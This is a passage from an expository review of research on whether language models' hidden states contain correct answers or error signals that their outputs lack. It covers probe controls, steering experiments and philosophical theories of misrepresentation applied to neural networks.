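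They gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each and studied the cases where the model ranked a wrong first token highest. They called a case readable if, at some middle or later layer, the right first token ranked above decoys from answers to the same type of question. For a question about a capital, the decoys would be the first tokens of other capitals.

Whether the right answer was winning depends on how one reads a hidden state that the model has not finished processing. Ruscio and Thompson used three methods. The first applies the model's own final step early, as Geva and colleagues had done with "Iron Man". The second estimates what the hidden state will become by the last layer, then applies that step. The third uses a trained probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, 36, 43 and 30 per cent of failures were readable by the three methods respectively, compared with 13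 per cent by a probe trained on random labels. Only 13 per cent of failures were readable by all three.

The readers find readable failures at roughly the same rate, but often not the same failures. A claim that a model "had" the answer to a given question therefore has to specify which reader found it. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating the measure as a belief state, since later layers may transform or suppress what a reader finds in earlier ones.

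They explain the failures by the selection margin:

margin = *z*<sub>right</sub> − *z*<sub>rival</sub>,

the final score of the right token minus that of its strongest competitor. Suppose the right token scores 6 and the rival 9. The margin is −3 and the model chooses the rival. If right answers typically score 10 when this model succeeds, raising the score to that level makes the margin +1. Lowering the rival to a typical 8 would leave it at −2.

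In the experiments, raising the right token's support to the level typical of successes corrected 83 to 92 per cent of failures. Adjusting the rival's support instead corrected only 3 to 8 per cent. The failures therefore seem to happen mostly because the right token has too little support, not because the rival has unusually much. Common words have an advantage, but removing the direction linked to word frequency corrected at most 5.4 per cent of failures.

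But the high success rate is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. The researchers have to know the right token to raise its score, and raising any token's score far enough will make the model print it. In all eight models, the edit also worked slightly less well on readable failures than on unreadable failures with a similar margin. If it worked by releasing an answer the model already had, it should have worked best on the readable ones.

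Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which a small change of format, such as "Q:" in place of "Question:", turned failure into success on some questions. Copying the hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, late in the network, corrected the first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. Copying a hidden state from a successful run on a different question corrected it in at most 12 per cent. The support for the right answer was therefore specific to the fact, and the model had generated it without being given the answer.

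### One token is not an answer

When Ruscio and Thompson corrected the first token by raising support for the right one during generation, the complete answer was right in only 30 to 38 per cent of the failures. The model might begin a surname correctly and then complete it as somebody else's.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come just from having the reply started for the model.

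The first token is also a hint, because knowing that Australia's capital starts with "Can" leaves fewer cities to choose from. To separate the effect of the hint from recognition of the right answer, Sok and colleagues compared correct starts with incorrect ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct starts more confidently, even when those starts were outside their own top candidates. This difference between right and wrong answers is visible in the output probabilities, without a probe. But it was of little use for finding an unknown answer, because the models still preferred their own wrong starts when the team searched over possible first characters.

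### What the probe is compared with

Any claim that a model's hidden states contain more than its output depends on how well the output was measured. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps between the two, but its way of measuring the output may understate what the output contains.

Armstrong and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice questions to find the direction from wrong answers to right ones, much as Marks and Tegmark had done with true and false statements. For each new question, they chose the answer furthest along that direction. On school science questions, this method was correct 80 per cent of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 48 per cent when using the model's own probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29 to 80 per cent. They concluded that models contain more information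 about correctness than their behaviour reflects.

The baseline scored each answer by the probability of its text, adjusted for length. This can be a poor measure of which answer a model would choose, since "oxygen" may beat "carbon dioxide" because it is the more common phrase. The usual alternative is to label the options A to D and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters, so that how common an option's wording is no longer affects its score.

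A comparison with the probability of the text can't show how much of the gain came from hidden knowledge rather than a weak baseline. The labelled examples may also have helped. On TruthfulQA, a direction taken from the science questions raised the accuracy of three small models by only 5 to 13 points, whereas one taken from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 45. Those 50 examples may show what kind of answer the test rewards, such as a cautious one, which the model can't infer from the question.

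The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using the direction from the science questions to choose among five of these answers gave 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.0 per cent for greedy decoding and 46.7 per cent for a perfect chooser. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since these answers were longer and more varied than those used to find the direction.

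Other studies have found that much of what probes detect is already visible in the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60 per cent of the probes' signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used the output, which raised the AUROC by a small but statistically reliable 0.002 to 0.06. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved on the prompt alone by about 3 percentage points or less.

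Some evidence does support hidden knowledge of quantities that models seldom have to state. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hidden knowledge may be real but concentrated in things that models express poorly, such as exact figures and rare names.

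### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The earliest probes had an easier task because some of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with more plausible falsehoods, keeping only those to which the model assigned nearly as high a probability as the true statement, or a higher one. The best average accuracy for Llama 2 7B fell from 83 to 77 per cent, so the probe did not depend entirely on absurd statements.

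They then tested the probes on sentences that the models had written. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept the questions on which about half the answers were right. The probes' average accuracy was between 56 and 59 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

This selection explains part of the drop. Each question supplied both right and wrong answers, so a probe could not succeed by recognising hard questions. It had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, as in Gekhman and colleagues' definition. But the selection also kept the questions on which the models' answers varied most, where the models presumably held the least information for a probe to find.

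The probes also read the last token of answers at least five tokens long, because Servedio and colleagues had discarded shorter ones. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is often weaker at the last token than at the tokens that state the answer. Both models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B, were old by 2025. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, and any errors in them would push the probes' accuracy towards 50 per cent. The result therefore shows a limit of one kind of probe in two small models. It does show that a probe's success on statements from a reference table is little evidence that it can detect a model's own mistakes.

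### Wrong by the model's own information?

When Gemma prints "BMW" and the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, the probe alone does not establish that the model was wrong by its own standards. A shop's price list and delivery notes might together imply that one price is wrong, but if nobody has compared them, nobody has concluded that it is. Similarly, a probe combines numbers from inside the model in a way fitted to people's labels, and nothing guarantees that the model ever combines them that way.

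The claim is better founded when the model's own computation favours the right answer elsewhere. Calderon and colleagues' models could state a fact in one context but not in another, and Ruscio and Thompson's could do so after a change of format. The wrong output then conflicts with information the model can demonstrably use, so it is fair to call it an error by the model's own information. For the Volvo B58, the evidence is mixed. When asked to check the answers, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", but it rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses".

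Even a clear conflict between a model's hidden states and its output does not show which is right. In Armstrong and colleagues' trivia test, greedy decoding was right slightly more often than the answer that the direction ranked first, so on some questions the output must have been right and the hidden-state ranking wrong. "BMW" is wrong because Volvo built the bus, whichever answer Gemma's hidden states favour.

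## Whether an error signal comes from the model or from the question

A probe can predict a language model's errors by detecting from its hidden states which questions are hard, since hard questions produce more wrong answers. An examiner can often do the same with an exam paper, without knowing anything about the candidates. When a probe works this way, its success is little evidence of what this particular model knows, because anyone who read the question could have made the same prediction.

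### What a question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) divides the information in a hidden state into two parts. One part describes the question, for example its subject and format, and another model could extract it too. The other part describes the model itself, for example whether it has learned the answer.

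A probe can predict a model's errors well using only information about the question. Llama-3-8B's success rate on one dataset varied widely between subject areas, so a probe could predict many of its errors by recognising the subject. The format of a question can also help a probe predict errors, because guessing works better with two options than with none. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, but only 25 of 100 open questions. A probe that detects only the format would have an AUROC of 0.75, counting ties as half.

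Mistakes in the answer key can also raise a probe's score. Seo and colleagues describe a dataset that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he was also a mathematician. If a model answers "mathematics", the observer marks it wrong. A probe can then predict the marks better by learning which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

To separate the two parts, Seo and colleagues estimate how well the question alone predicts errors and subtract this from the probe's performance:

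*A*(model) ≈ *A*(question and model) − *A*(question),

where *A* is a measure such as AUROC. They conclude that existing detection methods rely heavily on the question.

However, the subtraction can understate the model's part because the two parts overlap. Suppose a model fails to recall the name of an obscure footballer's father. The failure is a fact about the model, but the question also shows that the footballer is obscure, which makes failure more likely. The formula attributes to the question any information found in both the question and the hidden states, so it measures only what the hidden states add. Any control that compares a probe with the text of the question has the same limitation.

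*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) gives direct evidence that hidden states contain a measure of difficulty that different models share. It used probes to read the difficulty of problems from the hidden states of four reasoning models. The readings put the problems in nearly the same order for every model, with a rank correlation of at least 0.926 between any two. Simple features of the text explained about half of the variation in the readings.

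### Probes on another model's hidden states

One way to control for the question is to give it to a second model. If the second model's hidden states predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own do, the signal need not be specific to the first model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). To predict whether Llama's answers were right, for example, they trained some probes on Llama's hidden states and others on the hidden states of Qwen, Gemma or an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers but does not write answers. All the probes read the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer.

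Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state as a combination of two components:

*h* ≈ *z*<sub>public</sub> ⊕ *z*<sub>private</sub>.

The public component contains features of the question that any model could extract. The private component contains states specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact. The team calls private states privileged knowledge if they predict correctness.

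On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were generally no better than the best outside source at predicting its errors. The two were about equally good for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own states were better on the factual questions, by about 0.02 AUROC, but they were usually also the best outside source for the other two models, so they may just represent questions better. In mathematics, no model's own states beat the best outside source.

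This result could still hide privileged knowledge, because the models often succeeded and failed on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions with these results:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 40 | 10 |
| A is wrong | 10 | 40 |

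A probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B will be right, and contains no information about A. If we use it to predict A's results, it is correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.80. If a probe on A's own states also had an AUROC of 0.80, the scores would not distinguish the two probes, even if A's probe detected whether A had recalled each fact. The probes could differ on the 20 questions where the models disagree. B's probe is wrong on all of these, because B succeeds exactly when A fails. A's probe could still do well on them.

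Ashuach and colleagues therefore took the probes they had already trained on all the questions and tested them only on the questions where the two models disagreed. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own states minus that of the best outside source.

| Test questions | Factual datasets | Mathematical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.012 to 0.021 | −0.025 to 0.000 |
| Models disagree | 0.015 to 0.034 | −0.060 to 0.012 |

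On the factual questions, the advantage was statistically significant for all three models on all three datasets. In mathematics, there was still no consistent advantage. Probes that could detect non-linear patterns gave much the same results.

The team describes the factual advantage as about 5 per cent, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

(own − outside) / (1 − outside).

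For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 was 6.8 per cent of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside source and 0.53 for Gemma's own states. The same calculation gives an AUROC between roughly 0.5 and 0.6 for every model's own states on the factual disagreements. These figures are averages over layers, and the advantage reached 0.08 when the test used each model's best layer. Even so, a model's hidden states before it starts answering only weakly predict whether it will succeed where a similar model fails.

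Part of the advantage may also come from the outside probes being misled, as B's probe is in the example. On HotpotQA, the published figures work out to about 0.50 for Gemma's own states and 0.48 for the best outside source, so Gemma's own probe performed at about chance level. Misled probes can't easily explain the whole result, because the models' own states also beat the embedding model, which has no answers of its own to mislead a probe.

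In the factual tests, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew after that. This supports the idea that the advantage comes from recall, because it fits the account in which a model first gathers information about a subject and then extracts the answer.

Much of the overall signal seems to be the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. On the factual datasets, probes on these sentences kept 54 to 75 per cent of the original probes' above-chance performance. On MATH they kept 76 per cent, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate harder topics. On GSM1K, whose word problems mention savings accounts and sums of money, the probes did no better than guessing. Familiarity can be specific to a model,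 as with the known-entity features in Gemma, but models trained on similar text will be familiar with many of the same things.

The team concludes that mathematical difficulty depends on the structure of a problem, so any model can detect it. Another explanation is that the probes read the hidden states too early. A model could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematical problem but only 32 for a factual answer. If it makes a mistake halfway through the working, its hidden states at the end of the question may contain no sign of it.

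### Hidden states against the text of the question

Another control is to predict errors from the question's text, without using any model's hidden states. Vladimir Kazei did this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about later events. Kazei uses "confabulation" for a confident wrong answer, as opposed to a refusal.

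Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. One used the question's words and word pairs. Another used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. A third also used the subject area, and a fourth used a person's label for the question's likely difficulty. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B in per cent, with the best of the four classifiers in the third column.

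| What the classifier predicts | Always choosing the commoner label | Best classifier without hidden states | Hidden states | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, facts before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
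| Refusal or wrong answer, later events | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

A study that compared the probe only with always guessing the more common label would report that hidden states improve the prediction of correctness by 12.4 points, but the question accounts for 10 of those points. The remaining gain is within the variation between test samples, whereas the gains for refusals are about four times that variation.

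The contrast between refusal and correctness depends partly on which observer grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers against the answer key. Kazei repeated the comparison with labels from a Google research tool that could search the web, and these differed from Qwen's on 13 per cent of the answers. With the new labels, the probe's gain over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. The word-based classifier was not always the strongest of the four, but these changes still make the contrast look less secure.

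Hidden states improved error detection much more in Llama 3.2 3B than in the Qwen models. Kazei tested the models on two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, using samples in which half the answers were right. In Llama, classifiers using hidden states beat the best text-based classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 in Qwen3-1.7B. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's frequent refusals don't explain it either, since the gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points without them.

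Llama's signal also transferred better between datasets. A Llama probe trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another kept 81 per cent of its advantage over always choosing the more common label. In Qwen and Gemma 2 2B, the transferred probes did worse on average than that baseline. But this test counted refusals as incorrect answers and didn't compare the probes with predictions made from the question's text, so some of what transferred could be a tendency to refuse or a shared measure of difficulty.

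Kazei suggests that Llama's training explains its stronger signal. Meta tested Llama 3 models' knowledge and trained them to refuse questions they had answered confidently but incorrectly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar step. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same model with and without that step.

### Steering refusals but not correctness

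A hidden state may correlate with an outcome without affecting it, so Kazei tested for an effect by adding the refusal direction to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, an added vector slightly smaller in magnitude than the hidden state made 97 per cent of the answers begin like a refusal, usually with "As of". Only 30 per cent were refusals, because the model often went on to answer the question. When Kazei left the hidden states unchanged and forced the first word to be "As", 37 per cent became refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer opens, while the rest depends on ordinary generation.

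A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers. It did not uncover facts the model had been withholding. Of 30 answers that were originally correct, 93 per cent stayed correct.

Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. At the largest setting, 17 per cent of wrong answers became right and between 17 and 20 per cent of right answers became wrong, whether Kazei added the direction or subtracted it. If the direction controlled correctness, reversing it should have reversed the effect. Most of the changes came from a few questions where the model was already close to giving a different answer. Kazei ran this test on Qwen, where the correctness signal was weak, so we can't tell from it whether Llama's stronger signal affects its answers.

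Kazei explains the contrast by saying that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must contain that decision, while correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

A probe on the final hidden state can detect that a refusal is about to begin, because under greedy decoding that state determines the first word. The ten tokens that the refusal direction favoured most were all forms of "as". But the state determines the first word of any other response too, so detecting a refusal does not show that the model represents its own lack of knowledge. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, and a mention of 2025 may have been enough to trigger many of them.

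The claim that correctness is a relation to the world agrees with the changing-world argument and explains why a model could lack a correctness signal. It does not explain why Llama has a stronger signal than Qwen, since it applies equally to both. One of the main causes of a correct answer is that the model has learned the fact, and this cause is inside the model. Training can make it easier to read from the hidden states, even though the fact itself is outside the model.

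### What hidden states add to everything visible

The text of the question is only part of what an observer can see without opening the model. The observer can also read the answer, and often its probabilities and further samples. Ningzhi Li, Xiaojun Ma and Xiaofei Wang combined all of these in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, published in October 2026. Their baseline used the prompt, the chosen answer, its wording, its format, and statistics from token probabilities and repeated samples. They then measured the improvement from adding hidden states:

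Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline).

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and nonexistent codes counted as errors. The other used multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
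| Qwen, catalogue codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states alone did better on the codes than on multiple choice, but they added much less to the baseline there because it was already almost perfect. For Qwen, the codes by themselves gave an AUROC of 0.983. The same codes could appear in both training and test data, so the baseline could learn from the labels which ones were invented. The improvement was therefore tiny more because invented codes were easy to recognise than because the models' hidden states contain little information.

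The improvement also depended on how much of the answer the baseline included. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when the team added these explanations to the baseline, Δ fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052), still clearly above zero.

An error signal can come from the model even when Δ is small. The model produces the token probabilities and repeated samples, so if these reveal an error as well as the hidden states do, the signal still comes from the model, and an observer can find it without a probe.

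### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The most direct way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded runs in which the model had already stated an answer by then.

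On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used token probabilities. Kirin then tested whether difficulty could explain the probe's advantage, using 1,164 harder puzzles and adding six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. On these puzzles, the baseline's AUROC was 0.681 and the probe's was 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement, from −0.006 to 0.109, included zero.

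Comparing answers to the same puzzle gave a clearer result. In 73 test pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 64 to 83 per cent. The baseline did so 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Because both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, the puzzle's difficulty can't explain the probe's success.

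The probe may have been detecting answers that begin with their conclusion. The wrong answer did so in 78 per cent of all 237 such pairs. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the others. Kirin found this pattern after seeing the main result, so it needs a new test.

The signal was also available in the text. A classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the 73 pairs correctly. Holding the question fixed shows that a signal comes from the particular run, but an outside reader may still be able to detect it. The same caution applies to Gekhman and colleagues' evidence of hidden knowledge. "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question about the Volvo B58, so another model might also rank it above "BMW".

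The result has not yet generalised. The probe ranked 53 per cent of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems, and 57 per cent on the puzzles with a related version of Ouro. Both results are compatible with guessing. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a direction to steer Ouro-RLTT, and none consistently produced more correct answers.

### What remains as the model's own signal

After these controls, some evidence remains of a signal that comes from the model. A model's own hidden states predict its errors slightly better than a similar model's do on facts that only one of the two knows. In Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states predict errors far better than the text of the question does, although Kazei didn't compare them with another model's hidden states. Across repeated attempts at the same logic puzzle, something in the early reasoning distinguishes the runs that will reach the right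 answer from those that won't.

Some of this signal may reflect the model's own opinion of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The models' judgements usually agreed with the correctness labels, so a probe trained on those labels could have learned to detect either correctness or the model's judgement.

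To separate correctness from the model's own judgment, Lu compared right answers that the model confidently rejected with wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A direction fitted only to correctness labels ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests in which Lu fitted it to mathematics questions and applied it to film questions, or the other way round. Lu had recorded the hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

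Lu also fitted one direction to the models' judgements and another to correctness, balancing the judgements for the second. The judgement direction worked across subjects in every model, but the correctness direction did slightly worse than chance. These tests used only cases where the model was confidently mistaken about its own answer, so they don't show how often ordinary probes make this error.

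A model's judgement of its answer is specific to the model, unlike the difficulty of a question, but it can still be wrong. Lu explains the method with an example in which a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked, gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct. A probe that had learned to detect the model's judgement would score 197 as correct, although 14 × 14 is 196.

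## Whether an internal state can be wrong by the model's own standard

When a model rates 197 as the correct answer to 14 × 14, we call the rating wrong by our own standard, because we know that the answer is 196. For an internal state to represent correctness, it would have to be able to be wrong even if nobody ever checked it, so something about the model would have to determine what the state is about. Philosophers of mind have looked for something like this in brains since the 1970s, and their theories differ on whether language models have it.

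### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory holds that a state is about whatever it varies with, as the number of rings in a tree stump varies with the tree's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that meaning of this kind cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, because it means the same thing even when she is well.

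Thoughts can be false too, and the simplest theory can't explain how. Suppose horses cause a certain state in your brain, and one night a cow outside your window causes it as well. We want to say that you mistook the cow for a horse. But the state varies with the presence of horses and of cows at night, so the theory implies that it means "horse or cow at night" and that you made no mistake. Any error can be explained away like this, by including its cause in what the state means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form.

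Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish a feature's errors from part of what it represents. Suppose that a feature in an image model is active for all 500 horses in a test set and all 100 cows at night, but for none of the other 400 pictures. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 pictures correctly if it is a horse detector, and all 1,000 if it is a detector of horses and cows at night. The correlation therefore favours the second interpretation, under which the feature makes no errors.

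*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, applies this to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. One speaker, John, points out that if a network's horse feature sometimes became active by mistake, researchers who relied on correlations might conclude that it had several meanings. The same problem arises in deciding whether truth directions represent truth or popular acceptance. If a direction puts the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains on the true side, it could represent truth and be mistaken about this claim, or represent "true or widely believed" and make no error.

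Fred Dretske tried to explain error by how a state acquires its meaning. In his 1981 theory, a teacher makes sure during a learning period that the pupil's state responds only to horses. If a cow triggers it later, that is a mistake. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point. He also argued that a cow appearing at night just before the lessons ended would have triggered the state too, so the pupil may have learned "horse or cow at night" all along. If we answer that the teacher meant horses, we are using the teacher's thoughts to explain what thoughts are about.

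The first objection is less serious for language models, because developers stop changing the weights at a definite time. The second still applies, since what a network learned would depend on how it would have responded to text it never processed. Dretske's theory also sets a very high standard. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, by the end of the learning period a state must make what it represents certain, given suitable background conditions. Training text that mixes true and false sentences rarely provides that certainty.

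Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses. A cow seen at night triggers your horse state only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but horses could go on triggering it if cows stopped. Critics reply that an electrode could trigger the same brain state whether or not horses do. Researchers do something very similar to a language model when they add a direction to its hidden states.

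Another difficulty is that horses affect a text-only model through what people write about them. If the text stopped affecting the state, horses would stop affecting it too. But if people stopped writing accurately about horses, the same descriptions would still affect the state. By Fodor's test, the state would therefore be about descriptions of horses rather than horses. Human vision raises the same problem, because light patterns on the retina come between the horse and the brain, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

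### Millikan's appeal to functions

Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, argues that a theory has to distinguish a false representation from something that represents nothing, and that no single relation between a thinker and the world can do this. Both lack the relation that makes a representation true, so we can't use its absence to tell them apart.

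Ruth Millikan's solution uses biological functions, an approach philosophers call teleosemantics. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved them. Pumping blood is therefore a heart's function, even when the heart stops. Similarly, if natural selection preserved a brain state because it signalled horses, the state is about horses and is wrong when a cow triggers it.

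What a signal is about also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016), a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, explains this with monkeys' alarm calls. Suppose monkeys climb a tree when they hear a certain call, and this helps them survive only if a leopard is near. The call then means that a leopard is near, even if most calls are false alarms. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets point north, but they are useful because they lead the bacteria away from oxygen, so they are about oxygen. If a bar magnet held nearby makes the bacteria swim towards oxygen, the signal is false, although it still matches the magnetic field.

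It isn't always clear which effect natural selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a frog that snaps at flies. Its visual signal could be about flies or small black dots, since snapping at either fed its ancestors as long as most dots were flies. Millikan and others reply that we should look at what explains the benefit. A rabbit that freezes when it sees a dog is safer because dogs eat rabbits. It gains nothing by freezing at something that only looks like a dog.

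### What counts as success in training

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for this theory to apply to language models. On their account, the function of a particular setting of the weights is its role in reducing the loss. They don't think it matters that genetic mutations are random while training changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

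On this account, a model can succeed at its task by printing something false. Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages in the training text that mention how much of their brains people use say 10 per cent, and the rest say all of it. A model that copies these frequencies has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61.

If the model instead gives the true claim a probability of 0.9, its loss is

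−0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9 = 1.64.

So training favours the model that usually repeats the myth. Steve, the other speaker in the LessWrong dialogue, makes the same point about a model that prints "the earth is flat". He argues that the model is predicting text well by its own standard, and that the sentence is an error only relative to our understanding, much like a false sentence in Wikipedia.

A commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to functions and proposes that a state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions. If your horse state makes you confident that you will see a horse when you shine a torch, and you see a cow, you were wrong. If you expected either animal with equal probability, your state may be fairly described as meaning "horse or cow at night". The commenter also wants perceptions to be right or wrong about things that don't affect survival, such as whether a light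 in the sky is a star or a comet.

This proposal suits language models in one respect, because they assign an explicit probability to each possible next token, which can then be checked against the token that actually follows. But it still tests a state against text rather than truth. A state that treats the brain myth as accepted fact would lead to good predictions on a forum where people repeat the myth and bad predictions in a neuroscience textbook, even though the myth is equally false in both places.

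A network could also track facts in order to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that other researchers had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited these states, the predicted moves changed accordingly. If such a state marks a white square as black, the network is likely to predict an illegal move, which training would have penalised. We can therefore call the state wrong about the board by a standard that comes from the network's own training.

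Othello is an unusually favourable case because the recorded moves determine the position on the board. Ordinary text can be false, which makes the reply about rabbits and dogs much weaker. A rabbit gains nothing by freezing at something that only looks like a dog, but a model reduces its loss just as much by predicting a false sentence as by predicting a true one. Even a state that marks claims as true or false, like the one that emerged from training on Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial texts, might have the function of signalling agreement with the rest of the training text, which was the same as truth in those texts.

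*Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the hidden states of models that have only been pretrained represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words and phrases tend to appear together. On this view, a state is accurate if it represents the brain myth as common and mistaken if it represents the myth as rare. The paper adds that a system may not need representations of the world to understand it.

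This conclusion is plausible for claims that text often gets wrong, but it depends on a theory that has trouble with systematic mistakes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all struggle to allow for a state that is wrong in the same way every time. For example, if nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are always mistaken. If such mistakes are possible, showing that training consistently rewards a falsehood may not show that the model's state is accurate. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) offers another way to explain what a state is about. It argues that text-only models may represent the world if relations among their states mirror relations among real things and the models use this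 match in the right way.

### Whether training for accuracy changes the standard

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on people's judgements after pretraining gives some internal states functions that involve the world. They think pretraining may also do this, but only in limited domains. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that the later training could give the model a function directed at the world because the model is in effect being trained to align its outputs with how things are.

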